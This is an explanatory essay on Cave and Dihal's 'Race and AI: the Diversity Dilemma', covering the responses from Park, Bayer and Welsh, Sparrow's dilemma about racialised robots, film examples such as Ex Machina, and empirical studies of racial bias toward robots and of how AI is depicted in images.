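# "Race and AI: the Diversity Dilemma" by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2021)

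## What debate does the paper belong to?

*Race and AI: the Diversity Dilemma* is a five-page commentary on the apparent race of real and fictional intelligent machines. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, wrote it, and the journal Philosophy & Technology published it online on 8 October 2021. Cave and Dihal argue that machines that look or sound White appear in every kind of role, while machines that look like people of colour appear in only a few stereotyped ones, so the machines as a whole are varied but not diverse. Anyone who wants to change this faces a dilemma, because keeping machines White leaves people of colour out, while making serving machines look like people of colour repeats old racist ideas about who serves.

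The five-page commentary is the third piece in an exchange. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), a much longer article in the same journal, Cave and Dihal argued that Western culture pictures AI as White. Shelley Park, a philosopher at the University of Central Florida, responded in *More than Skin Deep* (2021). The commentary is their reply to Park, and it relies heavily on the 2020 article, which came out of a project called Decolonising AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes the project's subject as a vicious cycle in which a lack of diversity among developers and existing injustices shape the technology, which then perpetuates those injustices.

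Cave and Dihal write "White" for the ethnicity and "white" for the colour, because a robot can have a white shell without anyone taking it for a White person. Racialisation means giving a person or machine features by which people assign it to a race. These features include voice, name, dialect and manner as well as colour and face, so even a chatbot with no body can be racialised. The White racial frame is Joe Feagin's 2006 term for the stereotypes, images and stories through which Western societies rank races with White people at the top. Anthropomorphism is making a machine human-like, or treating it as if it were human.

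### The evidence of 2020

In 2020, Cave and Dihal argued that people in the English-speaking West mostly portray intelligent machines as White, and that the more human a machine looks, the more White its features become. They supported this with four kinds of example.

Cave and Dihal's main example of a humanoid robot is Sophia, a talking head from Hanson Robotics with a White woman's face. Saudi Arabia gave Sophia citizenship in 2017. For other humanoid robots, they rely on other scholars' observations, such as that the research robots Nao, Pepper and PR2 have white casings. They also quote Riek and Howard, who wrote in 2014 that the vast majority of robots in human likeness have Asian or Caucasian features. This is good evidence that Black and brown robots are missing but weaker evidence that robots are White, even though Riek and Howard went on to call most of the designs Eurocentric.

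Voice assistants have no face, so the evidence about them comes from speech. Mark Marino had described ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, as performing standard White middle-class English. Cave and Dihal add a story from Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology* about an Apple team working on English dialects for Siri. The team had already worked on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English when one member asked about African American English. His boss answered that Apple products were for "the premium market". This is a single anecdote, but unlike most of the other evidence, it concerns a decision that someone made knowingly.

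Cave and Dihal ran a small test of stock images. On 13 April 2020 they made two Google image searches through Tor, an anonymous browser, so that their search history and location would not affect the results. Many of the results for "artificial intelligence" were brains, circuits and other abstractions. Two pictures showed human hands, both White, and two showed humanoid robots, both white in colour. The second search, for "artificial intelligence robot", returned far more bodies, most of them white in colour, racially White, or both.

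White actors play many of the intelligent machines in film and television, including the Terminator, RoboCop, the replicants of *Blade Runner*, Ava in *Ex Machina* and Maria in *Metropolis*. They also voice HAL 9000 and Samantha in *Her*. The article names two recent television series, *Westworld* and *Humans*, as exceptions.

### Why White?

Cave and Dihal offer three explanations. The simplest is that White designers and film-makers copy themselves without noticing. They argue that White people in Europe and North America tend to think of others as having a race and of themselves as just people. A designer with this habit who tries to make something human-like will therefore make something White.

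Cave and Dihal do not think AI is portrayed as White only because White creators reproduce themselves. White authors have been giving extraterrestrials the features of other races for more than a century. In the late nineteenth century, writers turned the "Yellow Peril" into invaders from space with East Asian features. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, followed in 1934, and critics of the *Star Wars* prequels saw a West Indian caricature in Jar Jar Binks. If White creators simply reproduced themselves, these aliens would be White too, so the race of an imagined being is a choice.

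This argument is good, but perhaps weaker than it looks. A humanoid robot is supposed to resemble a human, whereas an alien is a stranger by definition. Someone who unthinkingly treats White as the default for humans would therefore produce exactly this pattern of White robots and foreign-looking aliens. The examples show that White creators can imagine intelligent beings who are not White, but not whether they still default to White when the being is meant to pass for a person.

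Cave and Dihal propose a further reason, which is that the White racial frame reserves for White people the qualities people expect of AI: intelligence, professionalism and power. Colonial powers justified their rule by claiming that other races were less intelligent, and they treated European reasoning as universal and everyone else's as parochial. People therefore imagine a machine with "general" intelligence as White. Much current talk about AI concerns professional work such as law and medicine, from which White institutions long excluded other people. As for power, they hold that a White audience can imagine machines surpassing it only if those machines are superlative versions of itself, like Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator. Even *Blade Runner*, whose plot they trace to stories of slave revolt, has White androids.

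The aliens are a problem here too. Ming is an emperor, and the invaders in the Yellow Peril stories are dangerous because they might win, so white audiences evidently could imagine a formidable East Asian enemy. Cave and Dihal might reply that an enemy can be menacing without being superior, but then their explanation would rely more on intelligence than on power alone.

Their remaining explanation is about a White utopia, a life of ease in which AI does the dirty and dull work and people of colour have no place, even as servants. At present, women of colour do a disproportionate share of the labour that gives wealthier households their leisure. Cave and Dihal argue that White culture has long associated people of colour with dirt and disease, and a White machine servant would spare its owner contact with them. They cite Jennifer Rhee's observation that advertisements for household robots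 show White families at leisure and leave out the women of colour who do this work now.

Together, the last two explanations seem able to explain almost any White machine, which is both a strength and a weakness. In one, a clever or powerful machine is White because the frame gives those qualities to White people. In the other, a humble domestic machine is White because its owner would rather not deal with anyone who isn't White.

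Cave and Dihal expect White images of AI to cause three harms. First, the images could strengthen the association between Whiteness and intelligence, and influence who considers a career in AI and whom employers think fit for one. Second, they could place machines above people of colour in a social hierarchy. People already tend to favour the suggestions of automated systems, and may do so more when the system seems White and the person it is judging is not. Third, the images could skew public debate towards the prospects of White middle-class professionals, when marginalised groups are likely to fare worse.

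The article presents these harms as possibilities, and the point about automated systems is openly speculative. Dihal was blunter in the University of Cambridge's announcement at the time, saying that the perceived Whiteness of AI will make it harder for people of colour to advance in the field. The article doesn't measure that harm or the other two.

Cave and Dihal describe their method as interpretive. They read prominent portrayals of AI using critical race theory, the scholarly study of how race and power shape institutions and culture. This kind of reading can reveal a pattern that people had stopped noticing and make a motive plausible, but it can't establish what share of all portrayals is White or distinguish between two motives that would produce the same picture.

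### Objections and counts

Sean Welsh rejected all of this in *The White of the AI*, a 2021 essay in the online magazine Quillette. He wrote that the essence of AI is "the automation of mathematics and logic", and that oppression has nothing to do with it. This doesn't answer an article about how AI is portrayed. If AI is mathematics, with no body or skin, it is more curious that so many pictures of it have white faces.

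Other criticisms in the essay are fair. Welsh counted 39 images in the article, 35 of them from the two Google searches, and noticed that the eighteen robot pictures show fewer than ten different robots. Welsh also thinks the white is just the colour of plastic and a white robot suggests race about as much as a white fridge does. The charge of cherry-picking is less fair. The Quillette essay lists *Westworld* and the Pepper robot among Cave and Dihal's omissions, but they had mentioned both. They did omit Kyoko, the Japanese android in *Ex Machina*, and the robots that Hiroshi Ishiguro built to look like himself.

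*Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa, 2021) offers better evidence on the question of sample size. On 27 February 2020, about six weeks before Cave and Dihal's search, the researchers had 200 software agents, which imitated people using a browser, look up "artificial intelligence" on six search engines at once. Search engines reshuffle their results at random, and using many agents evens this out. Two coders then sorted the top thirty results from each engine.

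Most pictures on the Western search engines were abstract, such as glowing brains and bluish figures, except in Bing's first ten results. Figures with an identifiable race were almost always White. Only Baidu and Yandex, the Chinese and Russian engines, returned any non-White figures, and these were nearly all human developers or users. Just two images showed the AI itself with black or brown skin.

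That answers most of the complaint about numbers, though the data came from one query on one day from servers in Frankfurt. It doesn't answer Welsh's objection to treating white plastic as a sign of race. Makhortykh and colleagues assumed the point Welsh disputes, because their coders followed Cave and Dihal in counting an android made of white material as White. Finding out whether people see race in a white shell would require asking people who look at one.

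Beth Singler's count avoids the difficulty because it concerns human skin. Singler collected 79 versions of the stock picture of a human hand reaching out to a robot's, in imitation of Michelangelo. According to AI Myths' *AI equals shiny humanoid robots*, the human hand was white in all 79 and male in 78. The result is very clear, but it is about the person in the picture, not the machine.

### Pictures since 2022

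The searches date from 2020, and image generators have since become another source of such pictures. *Generative AI models generate AI hype* reports an early test of one generator, Stable Diffusion, using four prompts about AI and twenty images for each. For every prompt, more than 90% of the images contained humanoids, compared with 11 of the first 20 results on the stock-photo site Shutterstock. When the testers typed "machine learning" instead of "artificial intelligence", the robots disappeared. The testers were studying hype and did not record race.

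*Your friendly AI assistant* (van Es and Nguyen, 2024) examines 50 self-portraits collected from ChatGPT between April and June 2024, of which 41 were clearly human-like. Van Es and Nguyen judged that several of the figures displayed Whiteness, but silver was a more common colour than white. The 2020 finding is hard to extend to silver figures, because silver is nobody's skin colour. Van Es and Nguyen were more struck by the figures' manner, as many were smiling helpers in offices and libraries.

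The result closest to Cave and Dihal's claim is also the least systematic. In spring 2025 the AI researcher Daniel Paleka asked ChatGPT's new 4o image model to draw itself as a human. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Sees Itself as a Smiling Brown-Haired White Man* reports that it drew much the same man with glasses whether Paleka asked for a manga, a comic book or a tarot card. When a Gizmodo editor asked ChatGPT how it conceived of itself, without requiring a human, it drew a cartoonish creature with big eyes.

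This fits the observation that Whiteness increases with human likeness, but it doesn't show why. One of Paleka's guesses was that OpenAI had chosen a "default person" so that the model would not draw real people. If so, the same man should appear whenever the model draws a human the user hasn't described. The picture would then support the simplest of the three explanations, that humans are assumed to be White unless described otherwise, over the one that ties Whiteness to intelligence.

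Work on news pictures has focused on other questions. In *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to sort pictures from AI news into ten clusters, then grouped these under three frames: psychological distance, dialectical relationships and sensationalism. Race is not one of the frames. None of these newer studies repeats the 2020 count with coders looking for race, and the image models they tested are no longer current. It is reasonable to guess that human-like AI is still usually depicted as White in late 2026, but the evidence is weaker than it was for the same claim about 2020.

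### Park's response

Cave and Dihal had ended their earlier article by calling for further investigation, and Park responded as a sympathetic critic. First, Park argued that gender works together with Whiteness, so that White male designers often model machines on idealised daughters, wives and secretaries rather than on themselves. Second, White machines in film and television follow many different scripts, and some of these machines are not intelligent at all. Third, hiring more diverse actors or engineers will not undo the White racial frame, because it extends well beyond casting. In *Race and AI*, Cave and Dihal agreed with all three points and argued that only White machines are portrayed with the variety Park had found.

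## Why do Cave and Dihal call portrayals of AI varied but not diverse?

Park's examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that machines are White because they are clever or powerful. Hollywood's female AIs are often seductresses, but in family comedies they are mothers, children and maids. Child robots such as David in *A.I.* are innocent and need protection. Odi, an ageing android in the series *Humans*, malfunctions and risks being scrapped.

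Park also doubts that all of these machines are fully White. The robot double of Maria in *Metropolis* has the same skin as the human Maria, but it appears as the whore of Babylon, riding a many-headed dragon, and flirts in a club whose name alludes to Tokyo's red-light district. Park sees Orientalist and anti-Semitic imagery in the robot, contrasted with a Christian, Aryan heroine.

So Whiteness can't simply signal intelligence and power. In *Race and AI*, Cave and Dihal accept that White machines range from the cute Pepper robot to the murderous Terminator. Their reply concerns who gets to have that range, and it goes roughly like this:

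1. The White racial frame treats White people as the universal humans. Richard Dyer, who wrote the book *White*, holds that in Western culture White people alone can be anything. Sylvia Wynter argues that one kind of person, the well-off White man she calls "Man", has taken over the idea of the human. Alexander Weheliye adds that Man looks universal only by contrast with Black, colonised, poor and disabled people, whom the frame treats as partial cases of humanity.
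2. White characters therefore stand only for themselves. Nobody takes a greedy White thug as a comment on White people, so White actors can play thugs and evil geniuses as well as heroes.
3. A character of colour stands for a whole group, and film-makers keep the character within that group's stereotypes.
4. As Cave and Dihal argued in 2020, the frame reserves for White people the qualities that popular myth gives to AI. They now stress generality, the ability to become anything, and add that the frame links these qualities with White men in particular.
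5. People who build or portray machines with these qualities therefore make them White, and give machines of other races only a few stereotyped parts.

Cave and Dihal claim that ideal roles go almost only to White characters, which allows White characters to play other roles too. Heroes and innocent maids are nearly always White, while thieves can be of any colour. Park could therefore list many dim or broken White robots without weakening the claim. A counterexample would be a machine of colour that is brilliant, powerful or good, and whose role isn't based on a stereotype.

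This saves the argument but creates another problem. If many White machines are neither clever nor powerful, then cleverness and power can't be why those machines are White. The most likely reason is that film-makers treat White as the default, an explanation Cave and Dihal found insufficient in 2020.

The word "general" also has two senses here: an actor who is general can play any part, while a machine that is general can do any task. Someone could believe that only White actors get a free choice of parts without believing anything about what an all-purpose machine should look like. To connect the two, the reply relies on the older claim that colonial thinkers regarded only European reasoning as universal, but it doesn't restate that claim.

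### The androids of *Ex Machina*

Cave and Dihal's main example is Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014). Nathan, an inventor, invites Caleb, a programmer, to test his android Ava. In the usual Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and tries to tell whether it is human. Nathan's version is harder because Caleb can see that Ava is a machine, and she still has to convince him of her humanity. Alicia Vikander, a White actress, plays Ava as clever, eloquent and creative. Ava passes the test and manipulates Caleb into letting her escape.

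In *Ex Machina*, Kyoko (Sonoya Mizuno) is a silent servant in Nathan's house. Nathan tells Caleb that she can't speak English. Caleb watches Nathan abuse her for spilling wine, and she later presents herself as sexually available to both men. She reveals that she too is an android only after this. In *Race and AI*, Cave and Dihal call this a second Turing test, which Caleb doesn't know he is judging. Kyoko passes because Caleb, and by implication the audience, can easily believe that a real Asian woman would live like this. She only has to fit a stereotype for Caleb to accept her as human, while Ava has to be remarkable. The third android, Jasmine (Symara Templeman), is Black and has no head, so she can't pass as human even in this limited way.

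The reading of Kyoko is the paper's best interpretation because it depends on what Caleb fails to ask, not just on casting. But *Ex Machina* may deserve more credit than it gets. Nathan designed Kyoko to be silent and servile, and when she turns out to be a machine, viewers can notice what they had accepted. Cave and Dihal praise other AI fiction for deliberately criticising stereotypes, but they don't consider whether this film does the same. Park isn't inclined to give it that credit either, since Kyoko helps to destroy Nathan but stays voiceless and servile until she dies.

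Gerd Bayer, who works in cultural and postcolonial studies, defended the film's diversity in a 2022 commentary in the same journal. He was answering the 2020 essay, not *Race and AI*, and doesn't discuss the later paper's argument about ranking.

Bayer counts seven robots in the film. Three are White, three are not, and the seventh is Ava. He thinks her race becomes blurred when she repairs herself with skin and arms from another robot, played by the Mongolian actress Gana Bayarsaikhan. In old surveillance footage, that robot demands her freedom and smashes her mechanical arms to pieces against the glass of her cell. Bayer also points out that a Hispanic actor, Oscar Isaac, plays Nathan, so the film's AI is the work of a Hispanic genius, while its White human, Caleb, ends up looking like an idiot.

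An even racial split among the actors doesn't refute the ranking, because it doesn't show who gets the best part. Cave and Dihal can also accept that some of the discarded robots are White, because on their account White characters are free to be failures. However, they are wrong to write that the film presents three androids. It presents seven, and the ranking from White to Asian to Black appears only if one leaves out the other four.

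The robot played by Bayarsaikhan is harder to reconcile with Cave and Dihal's argument. She speaks, has a will of her own and refuses to serve, so the film doesn't limit Asian women to roles like Kyoko's. But unlike Ava, she fails to escape, and her body is used for spare parts. Bayer sees Ava's patched body as a mixture that unsettles racial categories. Ava can at least as easily be seen as a White heroine who escapes by wearing an Asian woman's skin, a reading that would fit Cave and Dihal's argument well.

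Nathan is human, so he doesn't belong in a ranking of androids. He does count against the broader claim about who gets to be brilliant and powerful, though this depends on whether audiences see him as Hispanic, and Bayer allows that a drunken, oversexed Hispanic villain may also be a stereotype. Another of Bayer's examples, Will Smith's detective in *I, Robot*, isn't relevant because he is a human with a prosthetic arm.

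### Is the Terminator White?

In *The Terminator*, Arnold Schwarzenegger plays an android that comes to murder the future mother of humanity's saviour. Park considers the android a "dark" character, although Schwarzenegger is White. It is kept in shadow, often among dark metal androids with the same glowing red eyes, and Hollywood had often cast Schwarzenegger as a grotesquely muscled outsider, as in *Conan the Barbarian*. On this reading, the film is about the fear that savages will overrun a morally superior White humanity.

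Cave and Dihal disagree in a footnote to *Race and AI*. Following Dyer, they argue that a bodybuilder's physique takes planning and discipline, so it represents the mind's conquest of the body, a capacity claimed as White. They add that the Terminators can complete their missions only by passing as White and enjoying the access this brings.

The Terminator's muscles can't settle this, because one side sees savagery in them and the other sees self-control. The point about access is better because anyone can check it against the plot, although the plot requires only that the machine pass as human. Park's reading is also hard to reconcile with Park's own objection. If the Terminator isn't White, it can't illustrate the variety of White machines, and Cave and Dihal would expect a menacing machine to have "dark" associations. More broadly, if critics can reclassify any White villain as symbolically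 dark, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against them.

### What a count would need

Everyone in this dispute chose their own examples. A fair test would start from a list of AI characters compiled without regard to race. Coders would record each character's apparent race and, separately, its role, using definitions of "ideal" and "stereotyped" they had set beforehand.

The closest thing to this is a count by Molina García, Franco and Tajahuerce Ángel (2024), in *Artificial Women in Science Fiction Cinema*. They classified 83 artificial female characters, including robots, clones, holograms and disembodied AIs, in 62 films from an IMDb keyword list. They classed 92% of the characters as Caucasian and only two as Asian: Kyoko, and Sonmi-451 from *Cloud Atlas*. The other five had no human appearance and so no recorded race, so 76 of the 78 characters with a visible race were White.

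This strongly supports the claim that artificial women of colour are rare in film. It is much weaker support for the claim that they get only stereotyped parts, because two characters can fill at most two kinds of role. Similarly, if 97% of these characters are White, about 97% of the brilliant ones should be White even if film-makers ignored race when assigning those parts. Cave and Dihal need the White share to be higher among the ideal roles than among the servants and thugs, and two cases are too few to show that. One of the two, Sonmi-451, also fits their argument poorly, since she starts as a fast-food server and goes on to inspire a rebellion.

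The count by Molina García and colleagues contains no Black characters, so it must have missed Jasmine. This omission matters because a ranking would be easiest to see in small parts like hers. The count also suggests that White artificial women have a limited range of roles. Molina García and colleagues judged 70% of the characters hypersexualised, and the most common stereotypes were the object of desire (30%) and the villain (19%). Cave and Dihal concede that gender, class and disability divide White people too, and that the supposedly universal human is a well-off, able-bodied White man. Comparing Ava with Kyoko therefore means comparing two women whose range was already narrow.

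Sci-fi Interfaces' *gendered ai initial results* (2019) describes a larger survey, which covers 327 AI characters in film and television from *Metropolis* (1927) to *Upgrade* (2018). The survey records each character's gender, type of body, goodness, subservience to humans, and whether the intelligence is narrow, general or superhuman. One of its main findings is that only general AI has a gender. The survey doesn't record race. Adding it would make it possible to check whether general AI is also more often White, which is close to what Cave and Dihal claim.

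Their own research centre has another suitable list. The University of Cambridge reports that a team there narrowed more than 1,400 films to the 142 most influential featuring AI between 1920 and 2020. But the team studied the characters who create AI, and its finding that 92% of these scientists and engineers were men is not evidence about the race of the machines.

The evidence is better for human roles, which are the starting point of Cave and Dihal's argument. Coyne, Christensen-Duerden and Adams (2024), in *Disney in Black and White*, examined 319 major characters in 59 Disney animated films from 1937 to 2021. White characters made up 68.3% of the total and appeared as both heroes and villains, while characters of colour were significantly more likely to have supporting roles. The universal-human argument predicts this pattern, though the study covers only one studio.

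In a far bigger study, *On-Screen Inertia*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and colleagues (2026) analysed 76,815 American films released between 1900 and 2024. They mapped which actors shared scenes in a subset of 3,265 films, and found that White actors were more central to the story than expected and actors from every other racial group were less central. They also found that, among unnamed characters credited only by job, Hispanic actors were over-represented as cleaners and food workers, and Black actors as soldiers and builders. These associations changed little after 2000.

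Asian and Pacific Islander actors, however, were over-represented in computing and mathematics. This is also a stereotype, but it flatters their intelligence, so film-makers don't reserve cleverness for White people as consistently as Cave and Dihal suggest. This may be because these characters are background technicians rather than the figures who drive the plot. The numbers should also be treated with some caution because Ibrahim and colleagues inferred race from names, and a name like Will Smith gives an algorithm very little information about race. They also note that the pattern reflects real segregation in the job market, so film-makers may partly be copying the workplaces around them.

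Counting portrayals would still require interpretation. Neither Park nor Cave and Dihal mention the Oracle, a computer program in *The Matrix* and its sequels, though she is an obvious candidate counterexample. She was played by two Black actresses, Gloria Foster and then Mary Alice. A critic in The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, calls her the most important and complex character in the film. The critic contrasts her with the Architect, the Central European in white suits who made the Matrix and whose plans she keeps blocking. On this reading, the wise and powerful machine is a Black woman working against a White machine.

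A defender of Cave and Dihal could answer that the Oracle, a motherly Black woman who bakes cookies and guides the hero to his destiny, is a stereotype too. That may be right, but a determined critic could find a stereotype behind almost any character of colour after seeing the film. Coders would therefore have to decide whether characters like the Oracle count as stereotypes before they knew which view the answer would support.

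## What is the dilemma, and do people see race in machines?

If almost all intelligent machines are White, the obvious remedy is to make more that are not. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, had already explained how this could go wrong. Cave and Dihal took the dilemma in the title of *Race and AI* from Sparrow's *Robotics has a race problem* (2020), an article about humanoid robots for homes and workplaces. The argument has four premises:

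1. People assign a race to humanoid robots.
2. Nearly all of these robots are white in colour, so people probably see them as White, and a world of White robots leaves everyone else out.
3. The robots exist to serve. Because they also look like people, they represent people who serve.
4. Robots that look Black, Brown or Asian would therefore represent people of those races as servants or slaves, which repeats an old racist idea.

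A company does harm whether it keeps its robots White or diversifies them, though the harm is different in each case. Sparrow thinks the only way to avoid both harms is to build robots that people don't assign to any race.

Sparrow argues that a robot can have a race even though it has no ancestors, because race is a matter of how people treat each other, not of biology. On this view, a robot has a race if most people who meet it respond to it as they would to a person of that race, whatever its designer intended. Several companies told IEEE Spectrum, the magazine that published Ackerman (2018), *Humans Show Racial Bias Towards Robots of Different Colors*, that their home robots were white to match the decor. Even if that is true, the robots could still be racially White in Sparrow's sense.

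Sparrow says less about why showing people as slaves is harmful. He suggests that it might change how we treat real people, or be disrespectful whatever its effects, but he doesn't have the space to argue for either.

### Counting white robots

Sparrow counted robots in the Anthropomorphic Robot Database, a collection of photographs that gives each robot a score out of 100 for human likeness. He excluded those scoring 24 or less, leaving 125. Of these, 61 were entirely white and 21 were almost entirely white, together 66% of the total. Another 8 were mostly white with a large area of another colour, which brings the share to 72%. Of the rest, 16 were silver, 14 were a bright colour such as blue or red, 2 were grey, and only 3 were black or brown.

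This is good evidence that black and brown robots are rare, but it is a count of colours rather than races. In a companion essay, *Do robots have race?*, Sparrow mentions that five of the robots with white skin have clearly Asian hair or faces. Leaving those out lowers the top figure to 68%.

It also takes an argument to show that a white-coloured robot is racially White. Sparrow points out that White people's skin isn't actually white. He thinks Whiteness has more to do with supposed virtues such as purity, which glossy white plastic may convey better than a realistic skin tone. This is ingenious, but it doesn't show that people who look at a white robot think of a White person, and it leaves Sean Welsh's comparison with a white fridge unanswered.

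### Robots and slavery

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which humans create organic beings to work for them. The Czech word *robota* means forced labour. Sparrow told Scientific American (*Do robots have a race problem?*, 2026) that Čapek's robots clearly stood for workers. In the companion essay, Sparrow concedes that Čapek probably cared more about class than about the slave trade. The link with slavery became much stronger when Americans took up robotics.

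The plainest example is Rastus, a robot built by the American company Westinghouse in 1930. It had black rubber skin, caricatured Black features and cotton overalls, and in performances someone shot an apple off its head. A newspaper caption called it a "Realistic Mechanical Negro". Sparrow cites Simone Browne's argument that Rastus reassured White factory workers that they would keep their racial privilege even if robots threatened their jobs. He also draws on Louis Chude-Sokei, who found that arguments over whether robots could be sentient closely follow older arguments over whether Africans had souls.

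This history complicates the dilemma. A modern robot has a white body but does the work of a slave, and Sparrow doesn't know which will matter more to the people who meet it. If the work matters more, people may see even a white robot servant as Black or Brown. White robots would then no longer leave out people of colour, but a whole class of machines would represent them as servants, which Sparrow considers worse.

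### From service robots to fiction

In *Race and AI*, Cave and Dihal extend Sparrow's problem from engineers to artists, and so to the machines in film and television. This changes two of its premises.

Audiences can see the race of an android played by an actor, so no experiment is needed to show that they do. Ava in *Ex Machina* is White because Alicia Vikander, who plays her, is White. Cave and Dihal say only that fictional machines frequently serve, and some don't. The whole dilemma applies to an obedient android such as Kyoko in the same film, but much of it doesn't apply to a brilliant or powerful machine, because casting a Black actor as a genius doesn't repeat an image of servitude.

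The dilemma doesn't disappear completely, since many fictional machines are powerful servants that turn on their owners. Sparrow reads stories of robot uprisings as expressing White anxiety about slave revolts. A film-maker who casts a person of colour as the rebelling machine avoids the image of the contented servant but may revive that fear.

### The early experiments

Sparrow also helped to test whether people assign a race to robots. In *Robots and racism*, Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2018) recoloured pictures of the small humanoid robot Nao to match the skin of Black and White people, then asked Americans what race the robots were. According to Cave and Dihal's summary, 53% to 70% named the race that matched the colour, depending on the experiment, and 7% to 20% chose "does not apply".

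A direct question about a robot's race suggests that it has one, so Bartneck and colleagues also used a shooting game. A figure holding either a gun or a harmless object appears for a split second, and the player has to decide whether to shoot. In earlier studies with pictures of people, players were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, and quicker to hold fire when an unarmed man was White. Bartneck and colleagues found the same pattern with robots.

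The game also had a problem, because the participants had rated Black and White Americans before they played, which could have made them think about race. Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018), in *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, ran a pilot without such prompts, and a robot's colour made no significant difference to how people judged its emotions. But judging emotions is a very different task from deciding whether to shoot, and a null result from a pilot is weak evidence.

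Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, addressed the objection more directly. They had 106 Americans play the game with robots only, and asked about race afterwards. Players still took longer to hold fire when an unarmed robot was black than when it was white. The difference was 5 milliseconds in the first half of the game and 8 in the second, with response times of more than 600 milliseconds. Players shot armed robots of both colours equally fast.

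In a second experiment, Addison and colleagues added a brown robot and used three robot models with 312 new players. The overall bias disappeared, though players were still slower to spare a black Robosapien, a toy-like robot. Addison and colleagues suspect that the brown robot made the difference, which is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in length and in the number of backgrounds. The share of participants who identified the black Nao as Black or African American also fell, from 47% in the first experiment to 28% in the second. The race that people see in a robot seems to depend partly on which other robots they see with it.

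Bartneck told Ackerman that his team had used human skin tones instead of Nao's normal white plastic. The experiments therefore show that many Americans will assign a race to a robot with skin-coloured casing. Sparrow's count holds only if they also do so with plain white casing, and none of this evidence shows that they do.

In *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities*, Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018) collected YouTube comments on three female androids with much more human faces: Bina48 (modelled on a Black woman), Yangyang (who looks Asian) and Nadine (who looks White). Coders marked a comment as dehumanising if it was objectifying, racist or abusive. They marked 42% of the comments on Bina48, 36% of those on Yangyang and 18% of those on Nadine. Cave and Dihal wrote in 2020 that both the Black and the Asian android received over twice as many such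 comments as the White one. This is right for Bina48, but the ratio for Yangyang was 1.93.

The gap is large, but the study used only one android of each race, so something else about the robots or the videos could explain it. Counting racist comments as dehumanising also biases the result, because such comments can target Bina48 and Yangyang but hardly apply to Nadine. The study is better evidence that people recognise race in a realistic android, and that some of them are vile about it, than of how much race adds to the abuse.

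### Which robot for which job?

In a much larger study, *From Human Bias to Robot Choice*, He, Zhang and Barfield (2026) asked 1,038 Americans to make a choice that a buyer might face. The sample had roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White participants. Each person picked a robot for a building site, a hospital, home tutoring and a sports field. The six robots differed only in colour. Four had skin tones taken from photographs of faces, and the other two were silver and teal.

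The first 421 participants saw scenes with no people in them. They chose as follows:

| Job | Light | Medium | Brown | Dark | Silver | Teal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building site | 8.8% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 19.0% | 23.0% | 29.5% |
| Hospital | 27.9% | 15.0% | 7.6% | 4.3% | 21.5% | 23.6% |
| Tutoring | 23.5% | 9.3% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 24.5% | 30.6% |
| Sports field | 8.1% | 8.1% | 15.2% | 20.0% | 24.5% | 24.2% |

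Participants chose light robots over six times as often as dark ones for the hospital, and dark robots more than twice as often as light ones for the building site and the sports field. White people favouring their own colour doesn't fully explain this, since White participants chose the light robot for the hospital 17.1% of the time, compared with 37.9% for Asian participants.

The most popular colours, however, were silver and teal. Across the whole study, participants chose a skin-toned robot 47.7% of the time. Random choice would have given about 67%, because four of the six robots had skin tones. People may prefer not to give a robot a race when they have an alternative, or they may simply like the colour teal.

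The other 617 participants saw the same jobs with a human worker in the picture. Each person saw four workers. Two fitted a stereotype and were drawn from a Latino builder, a White hospital worker, an Asian tutor and a Black sports professional, while the other two were less typical for the job. The companion paper *Why That Robot?* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2026) reports that people picked the robot in the worker's colour 19.2% of the time when the worker fitted the stereotype and 6.9% of the time when the worker did not.

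Scientific American reported that seeing a worker made people nearly six times more likely to pick a matching robot. That figure comes from a statistical model's odds ratio of 5.93, which compares stereotyped workers with less typical ones. In percentages, people picked the matching robot a little under three times as often.

Even this probably exaggerates the workers' effect. Participants who saw no worker chose brown for the building site 11.9% of the time, light for the hospital 27.9%, medium for tutoring 9.3% and dark for sport 20.0%. The average is 17.3%, not far below the 19.2% for people who saw the stereotyped workers. The colours that matched the less typical workers were already unpopular for those jobs. The second group chose skin tones slightly less often overall, so the workers probably had some effect, but most of the gap seems to come from the jobs.

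### Dirt, cleanliness and race

Hardly anyone mentioned race when explaining their choice of robot. Researchers sorted 4,146 written reasons, mostly with the help of an AI model, and classed 52% as practical and only 1.2% as about identity. People said that a dark robot would show less dirt on a building site, or that a light one looked cleaner in a hospital. They were most open about race when choosing robots for sport, where one person explained picking a dark robot by saying that most athletes are Black.

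Participants' own race also affected their reasons for choosing a robot. White and Asian participants were more likely than usual to give emotional reasons when they chose a robot close to their own colour. Black participants who chose dark robots gave practical reasons 75% of the time. This suggests that racial mirroring (giving a machine the same apparent race as its user) may not create the same warmth for everyone.

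He and colleagues suspect that the practical reasons often hide a stereotype, though they acknowledge that this is an inference. A more innocent explanation is that colours have ordinary uses, since brown hides dirt and many things in hospitals are white.

If race is behind the choices, the pattern should be stronger for robots with a human outline than for machines without limbs. The researchers expected this, but in their statistical model, human likeness had no significant effect on the choice of colour. In the hospital, the light robot was most popular, at about 42%, in the middle of the range of human likeness. This is only a rough test, because the researchers didn't check whether the difference between jobs changed with the robot's shape. Still, the result gives some support to the idea that something other than race explains the choices.

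The servitude problem could arise under either explanation. If hospitals buy light robots because they look clean, and builders buy dark ones because they hide dirt, the robots will end up divided much as human workers are. Other people could later see race in that division even if the buyers never thought about it.

### Doubts from outside the experiments

In *A Kind Apart*, Banks and Koban (2022) found a much smaller effect. According to Scientific American, light or dark skin tone had "scant influence" on how participants stereotyped a humanoid robot, and they seemed to stereotype it as a robot instead. This conflicts with the idea that human racial stereotypes simply carry over to machines. It is easier to reconcile with He and colleagues' results, because people choosing among six colours have to think about colour, while people judging a robot may not.

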